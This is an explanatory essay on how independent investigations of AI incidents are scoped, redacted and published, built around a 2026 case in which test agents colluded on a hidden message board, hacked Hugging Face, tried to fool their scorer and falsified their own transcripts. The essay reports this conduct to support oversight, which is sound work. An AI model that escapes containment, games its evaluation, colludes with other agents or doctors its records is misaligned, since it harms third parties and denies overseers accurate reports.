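# Publishing the Findings of Independent AI Incident Investigations: Redaction, Intellectual Property and What Redacted Conclusions Can Support

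## Independent investigations of AI incidents: what they are and who publishes them

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or acted outside its authorised limits in a way that could have caused harm. An independent investigation is an inquiry by people who are not employed by the company involved. Because that company normally holds most of the evidence, outsiders can study the incident in depth only if the company gives them access or the law forces it to. A company that gives access voluntarily usually keeps a say in what they publish.

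Near misses belong in the definition because they are common and informative. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had documented 44 cases in which agents built by the large AI companies defied their users' wishes, escaped from a test environment or passed off false results as real, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A faked result may hurt nobody, but it is some evidence of what the same system might do when more is at stake. "Independent" means only that the investigators are not employees of the company, which may still influence them to some degree.

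### The records an incident leaves

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. After receiving a task, it runs a command or opens a web page, reads the result and chooses its next step, sometimes continuing for days. A transcript records an agent's actions in one run, their results and often the agent's reasoning. The reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers is called its chain of thought. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) compares it to thinking aloud. "Raw" chain of thought is unedited.

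Investigators want the chain of thought because a list of commands seldom shows why an agent acted as it did. An agent that opens a forbidden file may have misread its instructions or decided to ignore them. The reasoning text is often the best evidence of which happened, though a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

Redaction means removing information before publication because someone demanded it. It includes blacking out text, masking part of a name, rounding a figure and replacing a quotation with a paraphrase.

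### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well an AI system can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended the agents to be isolated from the internet and from one another. Some tasks may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of the company's models, according to OpenAI's public summary of the incident, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents stuck on such tasks began using an internal software service as an improvised message board. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files.

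About 700 of those agents later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained credentials and some private data, and gained administrator-level control of part of its infrastructure. No human had told them to do this. An unreleased research model powered about 95% of the agents in the attack, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol powered nearly all the rest.

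Hugging Face caught the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI began an inquiry after an internal alert on 19 July, identified its agents as the source the next day, and went public on 21 July. It had seen earlier signs in late May, when one of its teams saw an agent using a message board, and on 27 June, when staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it.

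### Four kinds of published account

Hugging Face, the affected party, published first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) rests on the company's own logs, which held more than 17,000 events. A victim can publish such material without the attacker's permission and describe in detail what happened on its own machines, but it lacks the attacker's side of the incident. Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent system had attacked it and reported the matter to law enforcement, but did not know which model was behind the agents or what they were trying to achieve. OpenAI identified the model five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In late July Hugging Face followed up with a 23-page post-mortem. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contributed to it, so this fuller version was no longer purely the victim's account.

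By then other people in the industry were asking for the rest. One question that Fortune (2026) printed on 24 July was how the model had rationalised its behaviour, and nobody outside OpenAI had the records to answer it. OpenAI promised a technical report and published it on 26 August. A company's own post-mortem can draw on everything the company has, and this one covers the incident from the first stray messages in May to the plan for preventing a repeat. It also includes admissions that reflect badly on OpenAI, such as the decision of 27 June. But OpenAI chose what to include. Forlini noticed that the 37-page report omits the prompt OpenAI had given the agents and contains no code, whereas Hugging Face had published lines of code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but their work reaches the public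 through OpenAI's report, so it is a check on the company's account rather than a separate account.

A third account, 91 pages long, appeared on the same day as OpenAI's. Three outsiders invited by OpenAI wrote it: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, who was working under contract to METR. METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center and became a standalone nonprofit at the end of 2023, according to the announcements collected in its *Updates*. It measures what AI agents can do on their own, reviews companies' risk reports and tries to defeat their monitoring systems. On 28 July 2026 it published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate incidents of this kind. The next day it reached an agreement with OpenAI under which the three spent six days on the company's premises and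 OpenAI could redact anything non-public.

The two reports only partly confirm each other, though their simultaneous publication can suggest otherwise. OpenAI drew on the outsiders' findings for its own report, while Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's text before it came out, and checking its claims was not part of their task. The reports also differ in emphasis on why the agents attacked. OpenAI's summary lists the search for solutions online as a primary driver. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers within hours of setting up the board, and attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI acknowledges this preoccupation with the scorer later in its report, so the facts are hardly in dispute. Still, someone who read only the company's summary could easily conclude that the agents were looking for an answer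 key, which is a less elaborate kind of cheating.

Public bodies with legal powers can publish a fourth kind of account, but none has yet done so for this incident. These bodies can investigate without a company's invitation and penalise companies that break the law. In October the European Union's AI Office was looking into both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had also broken into other firms' systems. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers this sort of internal testing. Formal investigations could open in December 2026 and could end in fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The United States Senate has also held a hearing, where METR's president, Chris Painter, testified. His written statement,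 *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems do. The facts about the agents' reasoning come from OpenAI or from people to whom OpenAI gave access.

### What the reader of a report cannot see

Even when a company invites investigators in and acts in good faith, it often regards the evidence the public would need to check their findings as its property. Wijk and colleagues, for instance, report that at least 20% of the agents in their dataset showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. That figure comes from an AI classifier, which they think applied the criterion too narrowly. Earlier, looser criteria, which also covered other ways of tampering with the scorer, had given about 50%. Anyone with the transcripts could fix a definition and count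 again, but OpenAI treats much of the text in them as intellectual property. Readers without the transcripts have to accept one of the two figures and the judgement behind it.

Redaction, limited scope and limited access can all leave evidence out of a published report. Redaction is the most visible of the three, and readers tend to attribute every gap to it, but scope and access can matter more.

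An investigation can only report on what falls within its scope. OpenAI set the dates for the METR–Redwood inquiry at 26 June to 13 July, and the parties agreed on seven questions. The message boards of May and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July fell outside those dates. The questions did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or how the behaviour had arisen in training. Readers therefore cannot conclude from the report that there were no problems in these areas. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took up requests from strangers on the board. The investigators could not pursue this suggestion because training was out of scope. OpenAI's summary, published the same day as the report, attributes the unauthorised communication to habits that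 spread from multi-agent training. This is plausible, but the public has only the company's word for it.

Access concerns what the company supplies to answer the questions in scope. Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model that drove the attack; OpenAI told them that it had locked its own researchers out of the model too. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for datasets. For their first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such limits can bias a conclusion without the investigators knowing. For example, transcripts chosen for signs of attack will make attacks look more common than they were. On the third visit, OpenAI provided a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random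 and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. From the result, they estimated that their dataset was still incomplete but that the agents in it accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

Redaction hides evidence from the reader, but the investigators have seen it and it has shaped their conclusions. OpenAI, for example, removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. Because investigators know what was removed, they can tell the reader whether it mattered. Wijk and colleagues state on their first page that, except where they noted it, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. A statement like this covers only redaction, not whether the investigators saw everything relevant or asked the right questions.

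Two later METR publications show how much the limits on investigators' access can differ from the limits on what they publish. Both assess risk at Anthropic rather than investigate an incident. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that Anthropic made no redactions, although it could have vetoed the whole review, and that they worked solely from Anthropic's internal risk report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much greater access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative. A reader who judged the two by the amount of redaction would trust the review more, even though it was based on far less access.

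Some of the gaps in the Hugging Face record have causes other than redaction. Technical resets wiped parts of many transcripts, and in at least 96 of them the agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions, in what appear to have been small trials. Many transcripts also ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Three people with six days could read only a small fraction, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Cotra told reporters that the team did not believe the model had deceived them but could not confirm this, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. Wijk and colleagues say these limits make them less confident that they understand this incident than they are about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

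## What AI companies keep confidential, and on what grounds

### Trade secrets

Much of what AI companies call intellectual property is unpatented know-how, such as training recipes and internal software. Patenting it would require them to publish it. Trade secret law protects information without registration, but only while it stays secret.

The United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), which the Defend Trade Secrets Act amended in 2016, sets the federal test for a trade secret. Almost any business, scientific or technical information can qualify if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The information must also have independent economic value because it is not generally known to, or readily ascertainable by, another person who could profit from disclosing or using it. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) has a similar test: people who normally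 deal with that kind of information do not generally know it or have easy access to it, it has commercial value because it is secret, and whoever controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Because both tests depend on what specialists and rivals know, a training technique that every AI laboratory uses is not a trade secret, even if the public has never heard of it.

A company can show a trade secret to outsiders without losing it, provided they accept a duty of confidence. The confidentiality agreement counts towards the reasonable measures the law requires to keep the information secret, and it makes disclosure without the company's consent unlawful under both US and EU law. Publication ends the protection because the information becomes generally known and no longer meets the definition of a trade secret. Neither law gives the owner an exclusive right to the knowledge, so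 a rival who learns it lawfully may use it. The company could sue an investigator who published without permission, but according to the EU directive's preamble, a holder cannot regain its earlier position after a public disclosure.

Companies insist on reading drafts because investigators do not always recognise a secret. The name of an internal tool or the size of a training batch may look like background to them, but a rival's engineers may learn a good deal from it. If the company approves a draft that still contains such a detail, it has consented to the disclosure and cannot sue anyone over it.

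Companies can easily claim trade secrecy too broadly. The directive excludes trivial information, but it covers facts that are secret "as a body", even where specialists know each of them separately, so a company can object to a paragraph in which no single sentence is secret. A company redacting a draft also doesn't have to prove its claim, as someone would in court. In criminal cases, for example, the government must show that the owner took reasonable measures to keep the information secret, according to the commentary in the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Trade Secret—Defined*. A company's agreement with the investigators may not mention trade secrets at all. OpenAI's agreement with Wijk and colleagues allowed it to remove anything non-public, a far larger category.

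European law has an exception for disclosures that reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity in order to protect the general public interest, but it probably gives invited investigators little freedom. An agent's misbehaviour is not necessarily misconduct by the company that built it. The directive that contains the exception also does not change contract law, so the company might still sue the investigators for breach of their agreement. Investigators who relied on the exception would also struggle to get access to another company.

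### Raw chains of thought

Distillation means training one AI model on the responses of another. Developers often do this legitimately, for example to make a smaller and cheaper version of their own model (the think tank CNAS, 2026). A rival can also do it without permission, by sending the stronger model large numbers of prompts and training a "student" model on the responses. Chains of thought are especially useful for this because they contain the steps that led to an answer as well as the answer. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) treats long reasoning traces as a weakness of advanced models for this reason, and proposes changing how a model chooses its words so that student models learn less from its responses.

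AI companies have since reported large-scale distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It said that one of them, DeepSeek, had asked Claude to write out step by step the reasoning behind answers it had already given, and that another, Moonshot, had tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. OpenAI and Google disclosed similar attempts against their own models that month, according to Just Security. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, OpenAI described an operation to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The earliest activity dated from the first week of July.

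Two company experiments from autumn 2026 compare raw reasoning with summaries of it. Anthropic trained student models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. The student trained on full traces scored 80.4%, and the one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, according to 许 in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. OpenAI found the same pattern in coding and defensive security work, according to O'Shei (2026) in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. Both companies have a commercial interest in this result, but Anthropic also turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers, which suggests that its concern is sincere. The scores don't show how much a student gains from summaries alone, because 许 gives no figure for a student trained on neither.

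What these results imply for an incident report depends on how much reasoning it would publish. The smallest of the three campaigns that Anthropic described involved more than 150,000 exchanges. A report that quoted 200 passages of 50 words each would release 10,000 words, far too little to train a competing model. The case for withholding whole transcripts is much stronger, because a public archive of all the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received could be valuable training data. Distillers don't have to query the model themselves to get such material. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes buying other people's conversations with a model as a method that companies struggle to prevent.

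Companies may become stricter about publication as they block direct ways of extracting data from their models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new safeguards cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99%. O'Shei reports that one kind of attempt to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. If raw reasoning becomes this hard to extract, any that a company publishes will be more useful to a rival.

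A short quotation can still reveal something sensitive, such as confidential instructions or an internal safety rule that the model repeats. That is a reason to remove that passage, but it has little to do with distillation. A company overuses the distillation argument when it applies it to quotations of any length. O’Shei objects to the broader habit of treating reasoning as proprietary, because an agent's reasoning often gives the first sign that it has stopped following orders. He is concerned with customers who run agents, but readers of an incident report also need to see the reasoning, because a paraphrase gives them only the investigators' interpretation and no means to question it.

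### Training methods, run lengths and infrastructure

The American definition of a trade secret expressly includes methods, techniques and processes, so it easily covers details of how a company trains its models. A company may go through many expensive failures before it finds a training method that works, and a rival that reads about the method can avoid those failures. Anyone who knows how long a training run lasted, and the number and type of chips it used, can estimate what the run cost and how large the company's next model might be. A description of the company's computing infrastructure can help rivals copy it and intruders navigate it.

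Withholding this material is often reasonable, but it can leave readers without an explanation of the incident. If agents cooperated with strangers because their training had rewarded teamwork, other developers need to know that to check their own models. A statement that "aspects of training contributed" would not help them. Investigators could often protect the secret and still share the lesson by giving less detail. For example, they could report that the company rewarded agents for helping one another but omit the formula and the number of training steps. A company that removes even the general statement is using this ground for confidentiality too broadly.

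These secrets also lose value over time. A figure that would reveal a company's plans this month may be of little interest to rivals in a year, when they have moved on to other methods. A permanent redaction therefore lasts longer than the trade secret argument can justify.

### Unfixed security flaws and methods of attack

An incident report may describe a weakness that attackers could still exploit. Publishing it could harm anyone who runs the same software, including companies that had no part in the incident. Security researchers commonly tell the software's maker first and publish after the repair. A redaction made for this reason should therefore be temporary, and a company that keeps it after the repair needs another reason.

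Attack methods are harder to publish safely because a technique can still work against other systems after one has been repaired. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* makes a related argument that protecting exact reasoning traces is a matter of cyber safety, since a rival could use them to give its own model hacking skills without adding comparable safeguards. The argument is especially strong for the Hugging Face transcripts, in which hundreds of agents reason their way through a successful attack.

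The security argument applies much less to a description of what went wrong in the company's defences. Attackers gain little from learning that a monitoring system raised an alert and staff dismissed it, especially once the company has changed its procedures, but other companies may learn a lot from it. It is fair to ask of any security redaction whether an attacker could use the missing sentence. Even Hugging Face, which had good reason to fear a repeat, published technical details of the attack.

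### Names and data of other people

An agent's transcript records whatever the agent has read, which may include passwords and private messages. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, by the security company Snyk, lists credentials and personal information among the data that attackers could extract from agent logs. Publishing the Hugging Face transcripts unedited could therefore expose the victims of that attack a second time. This reason for confidentiality protects people who had no say in the investigation, and the company cannot waive it for them.

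Privacy is also a ground for withholding employees' names. Staff who expect to be named in a public report may be less candid with investigators, and a junior engineer's mistake can damage their reputation for years. A report can usually omit names without weakening its findings, but omitting roles can weaken them a great deal, because readers need to know whether a decision came from a new recruit or from the head of security. A report that refers only to "staff" may protect the company's leadership more than anyone's privacy. Researchers who depend on confidential interviews can solve this by replacing each name with a code and keeping whatever readers need to weigh the statement. The study of data breach lawyers described below lists its lawyers as A1 to A23, so readers can follow one person's answers across many questions without learning who it is.

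### Lawsuits and legal privilege

In American civil cases, each side can force the other to hand over relevant documents through a process called discovery. A candid incident report can therefore become evidence against the company that commissioned it. Two legal protections limit discovery. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and its lawyers, and can extend to consultants whose work the lawyers need in order to give advice. The work product doctrine covers material that lawyers or their consultants prepare because they expect a lawsuit. To gain these protections, companies often have an outside law firm hire the investigators.

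A 2020 ruling against Capital One, an American bank, showed that this arrangement can fail. The bank had signed an incident response contract with the security firm Mandiant in January 2019, according to Hunton's *Forensic Report Deemed Not Privileged*. Later that year it discovered a breach that had exposed the data of about 106 million applicants. On 24 July, the bank and its law firm, Debevoise & Plimpton, entered a new agreement with Mandiant for forensics, malware analysis and repair, according to Byte Back's *Breach Report in Capital One Litigation Not Privileged* (2020). The first customers sued six days later. Mandiant delivered its report to Debevoise in September, and Debevoise passed it to the bank's legal department and board. About fifty employees, four federal regulators and an accounting firm also received it, according to the law firm Willkie (2020). In December the bank reclassified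 the cost of Mandiant's work as a legal expense.

When the customers asked for the report, Capital One claimed that it was work product. A magistrate judge rejected the claim on 26 May 2020 because the bank had not shown that, without the litigation, it would not have obtained a report in substantially the same form, according to Hogan Lovells' *Cyber investigations and privilege*. Faegre Drinker's *Disclosure Ordered of Data Breach Incident Response Report Prepared for Outside Counsel* explains that the report's wide circulation counted against the bank because it pointed to business and regulatory purposes. A district judge upheld the order on 25 June. The ruling gave companies a reason not to share a report with the people who could learn from it, since sharing made the report harder to protect in court.

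Woods, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons Lost*, studied how lawyers respond to this risk. They conducted 69 interviews, with 28 lawyers, 20 technical investigators, 16 people from the insurance industry and five others. In the first stage, they examined how insurers choose and pay investigators. They found that lawyers had a central role in investigations, so in the second stage the researchers asked what the lawyers advise and why. They coded the interviews by strategy and sent participants a written summary for comment instead of holding a public workshop, which the lawyers had indicated they would not attend.

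Most of the lawyers discouraged formal reports or written recommendations. They feared that a list of improvements would give plaintiffs a "road map" by implying that the company could have prevented the breach. One lawyer estimated that about 75% of cases produced a written report before the Capital One ruling and at most 25% did after it. An investigator estimated that formal reports were requested in under 5% of cases. When there was a report, some lawyers edited it line by line over video calls, and one investigator recalled a long argument over whether a report could state that "the server was vulnerable". One regulator had mostly stopped asking for reports because companies rarely had them.

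The percentages are individual recollections, and the study cannot establish how much security suffered as a result. Some participants saw no harm, and most of the lawyers thought companies were just as likely to act on spoken advice. The researchers did not record how many people declined an interview, and they believe their findings about lawyers describe the United States better than other countries. Still, lawyers had little reason to exaggerate their part in keeping findings off paper, and investigators independently described the same trend. Hiring investigators through lawyers has also persisted. In June 2026 the law firm Greenberg Traurig still recommended a three-party agreement to help preserve privilege, in advice republished as Mondaq's *Cyber Incident Response*.

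No comparable study of AI incidents exists, but AI companies face the same discovery rules in American courts. An investigation intended for publication cannot stay confidential as a whole, so a company worried about lawsuits can run a separate inquiry through its lawyers and refuse to share the results. Most lawyers in the study believed that giving documents to third parties weakens a later claim of confidentiality. The company can also tell staff to report problems by telephone rather than in writing. Neither step leaves a visible gap in the published report, because only what the investigators have found and written down can be redacted, so privilege can keep more out of the public record than the redactions suggest.

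### When "intellectual property" covers several motives

Companies often give "intellectual property" as the reason for a redaction, which identifies a legal interest but not the motive. Suppose a developer shortened a stage of safety training to release a model sooner, and found that the model performed just as well on ordinary tasks. Rivals would like to know that, but it would also look very bad in a report on an incident that the shorter training might have caused. The developer could redact it to protect a trade secret, to avoid embarrassment or for both reasons, and the published page would look the same in each case.

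Neither legal definition distinguishes between these motives, so a fact that meets the test remains a trade secret however embarrassing it is. The preamble to the European directive treats information as commercially valuable if disclosing it would harm the holder's business or financial interests, and a company could argue that disclosing an admission of carelessness would cause such harm. A court could reject that argument because the same passage requires a legitimate interest in confidentiality, but no court reviews a voluntary report before it is published.

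Readers have some clues to a company's motive for redacting a report, though none is decisive. If a company advertises a technical detail when launching a product and then calls the same kind of detail secret in an incident report, secrecy is probably not its real concern. Removing a conclusion is also harder to justify than removing the figures behind it. A company that publishes damaging admissions, as OpenAI did, is less likely to be redacting only to avoid embarrassment. The investigators can judge whether the missing text was technical, but they usually cannot tell what the motive was either. When readers decide how far to trust a conclusion, the effect of a redaction matters more than its motive, because a company acting in good faith can still remove the most important evidence.

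### How investigators protect what they see

A company is more likely to open its records to investigators who can keep them confidential. In a February 2026 post, METR described how it protects the confidential information AI companies share with it, including access to unreleased models. Its policy sorts information into six levels, from public to restricted even within the organisation. Documents and chat channels are prefixed with their level so staff don't have to remember it. METR gives each unreleased model an invented animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which company is involved. Only the researchers working on a model can see its outputs, and they keep a private copy of the analysis software for each project.

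Many of METR's confidentiality rules are meant to prevent accidental disclosure. METR warns staff about calendar entries that appear on screens outside meeting rooms, and about betting on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge. Even denying that METR has access to a model can reveal information, because people can then draw conclusions when staff decline to answer. New employees practise responding to awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses. Technical controls, such as approved devices and alerts for unusual access, guard against theft and dishonest insiders.

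These precautions reduce the quality of the work, because fewer colleagues can see a transcript and notice that the team has misread it. METR also tells its staff to use only public information when commenting on an AI developer. An investigator who follows that rule cannot answer critics of a published report by citing evidence that the company removed from it.

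## How the agreement with the company sets scope, access and redaction rights

An engagement agreement sets out which questions outside investigators may ask, which evidence they will receive and what they may publish. OpenAI reached one with METR and Redwood Research on 29 July 2026, and the investigators arrived at its offices that evening. They had probably seen little or none of the evidence when they agreed to these limits, so they could only guess which exclusions would matter.

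### The seven questions

Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part in the attack, and did OpenAI use them internally, only for testing, or without meaning to release them?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
3. What were the agents' key actions, and in what order?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
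5. Did the agents actively try to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did separate copies of the models collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the nature of the ExploitGym test contribute to the misbehaviour?

The first six questions resemble those in the proposal METR had published the day before, so OpenAI did not dictate the whole list, but it did request the seventh. The seventh question is reasonable because other developers can use the same benchmark, ExploitGym, and the answer was informative. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, and the investigators concluded that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

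But the seventh question also directs attention to the test. The investigators could explain how ExploitGym had encouraged the misbehaviour, but could not examine whether OpenAI's training had done so, and this may make the benchmark look like a larger part of the cause than it was. They partly corrected for this by describing OpenAI's decisions to launch tens of thousands of agents at once and to give some of them enough budget to run for days.

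METR's proposal included three topics that the agreement left out: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training and could be corrected. The parties also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and repair plans. The remaining scope was mostly a description of what the agents did and thought. A regulator or a customer would probably care more about the excluded topics, because they bear on whether such an incident could happen again. It is unclear who proposed each exclusion. The two days originally planned would have been very short for a study of training.

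Some narrower exclusions appear only in the footnotes. The investigators did not examine whether the research model had contributed indirectly to OpenAI's public products, for instance by generating training data. They also did not check whether agents had used the message board to attack targets other than Hugging Face.

### The dates

OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. It told the investigators that a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory, the internal software service that the agents used as a message board, on 26 June. The last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July, a date that Hugging Face's account and the transcripts both support. The investigators had to rely on OpenAI's word for the start date, because checking whether agents had gained such access earlier was out of scope.

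The agreement covered eighteen days, but the investigators had detailed evidence for only about seven. Almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. On 6 July OpenAI had switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory, which erased the earlier messages, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch. For the rest of the period before the switch, they relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps. This gap in the evidence is probably why some accounts date the inquiry to 7 to 13 July.

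An event can fall within the investigation's dates but outside its scope. OpenAI publicly disclosed that its staff had decided to let the ExploitGym run continue after the alert of 27 June. The investigators had no mandate to ask why, because none of the seven questions concerned the conduct of OpenAI's staff.

The end date also weakened the answer to the fifth question, on concealment, even though that question was in scope. The message board was one of the two main sources of evidence on concealment, and OpenAI copied its contents on 20 July. By then, agents had administrator permissions on a group of machines running Artifactory, which probably made it feasible for them to edit or delete messages. The investigators did not have the transcripts from after 13 July that might show whether agents did so. They thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board significantly, because every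 attempt they had seen to delete messages had failed, but they could not rule it out.

### Access, time and money

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and attested that these were unredacted. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack, so they could not, for example, repeat a task with one instruction changed to see whether the agents still looked for a way to cheat. They had to infer causes from what the agents had written.

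The original plan was for the investigators to spend two days at OpenAI, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August, after they questioned how it had compiled the data, and again on 15 and 16 August, when it gave them a much fuller set of transcripts. The extra days changed the findings. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as writing that the team's understanding of the incident and of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" during the last visit. For example, the investigators had taken "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects, but learned on that visit that it was an agent's name, usually that of an agent that had organised much of the work.

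If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the public account would have been considerably less accurate. The company deserves credit for inviting the investigators back, but nothing in their description suggests that they could have insisted on returning.

OpenAI paid nothing for the investigation, in line with METR's policy, but provided free use of its models. The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth over the six days to analyse the data. OpenAI raised their usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. It also gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters for hacking-related material, which had interfered with the analysis.

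The credits went into the inquiry and did not enrich METR, so they differ from a fee. But because AI agents did most of the analysis, the inquiry depended on OpenAI's generosity from one visit to the next. Even investigators with their own computing budget would still need OpenAI's permission to run its confidential transcripts through another company's model, and OpenAI might well refuse.

### What OpenAI could redact

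OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their engagement at a high level, but it could redact any other non-public information. That includes nearly everything of value in an incident report, such as the number of agents and their reasoning. On a strict reading, OpenAI could have removed a finding as well as the evidence for it, since a finding drawn from confidential records is also non-public. In practice, the two sides negotiated wording to describe what was missing.

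Because of the one guaranteed exception, readers know that OpenAI set the dates and that training was out of scope, and they can interpret the report accordingly. If OpenAI had also been able to remove the list of exclusions, readers might have assumed that the investigators had looked into training and found nothing wrong.

### From comments to a veto

Other agreements give companies more or less power than this one. The weakest right lets a company read the draft and comment on it, while the investigators decide what to change. This gives investigators the most freedom over the text, but a company that can't remove a secret later has a strong reason not to show it to them. If the company withholds evidence from the start, the investigators and their readers may not notice. Comment-only terms therefore work best for investigators who can demand records and don't need the company's invitation.

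A company with a somewhat stronger right can require redactions, but only on certain grounds. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, agreed terms of roughly this kind with OpenAI in November 2026. According to Apollo's summary of the terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

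Under terms like these, a company can share its secrets with reasonable safety, and investigators can resist an improper redaction by citing the agreement instead of relying on the company's goodwill. The word "simply" weakens this protection because embarrassing findings about an AI company usually rest on confidential evidence. The company can therefore nearly always offer a second reason for a redaction, and someone has to decide whether that reason is genuine. How well unwelcome findings are protected will depend largely on who makes the final decision. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover oversight and dispute resolution.

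Apollo also agreed not to publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This protects the public from rumours, but it could also have kept a useful lead out of the Hugging Face report. Wijk and colleagues could not check the researcher's remark about training agents to collaborate, so under Apollo's terms they would have needed OpenAI's attestation to print it.

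The July agreement gave OpenAI more control, because it did not limit the grounds for a redaction. A company with that power risks little by opening its records, which may help explain why OpenAI handed over whole transcripts. But it also makes negotiating the text harder for the investigators. They cannot accuse the company of breaking a rule, so they have to argue each case on its merits and risk some goodwill every time. They are likely to save their objections for the most important passages and give up smaller details that readers would have found revealing.

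The strongest right a company can hold is a veto over publication. Anthropic held one over the review by Jurkovic and colleagues but did not use it. The investigators made minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback but changed none of their conclusions. This is reassuring about that review but shows little about vetoes in general, because readers see only the reports that companies have allowed. If investigators complete ten reviews, four of them damaging, and companies block three of those four, the public sees seven reviews, only one of them damaging, and may conclude that problems are rare. Investigators who expect a veto may also soften a report in advance because they think a mild report is better than none.

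### The silent exit

A company can also keep information from the public by leaving an assessment before it ends. METR offered this option in a pilot that began in February 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, it wrote one public report on all four.

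METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, explains that any company could withdraw without public notice at any time until it approved the release of non-public information about itself. METR calls this a silent exit. METR also let the companies redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and mentioned a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to their comments.

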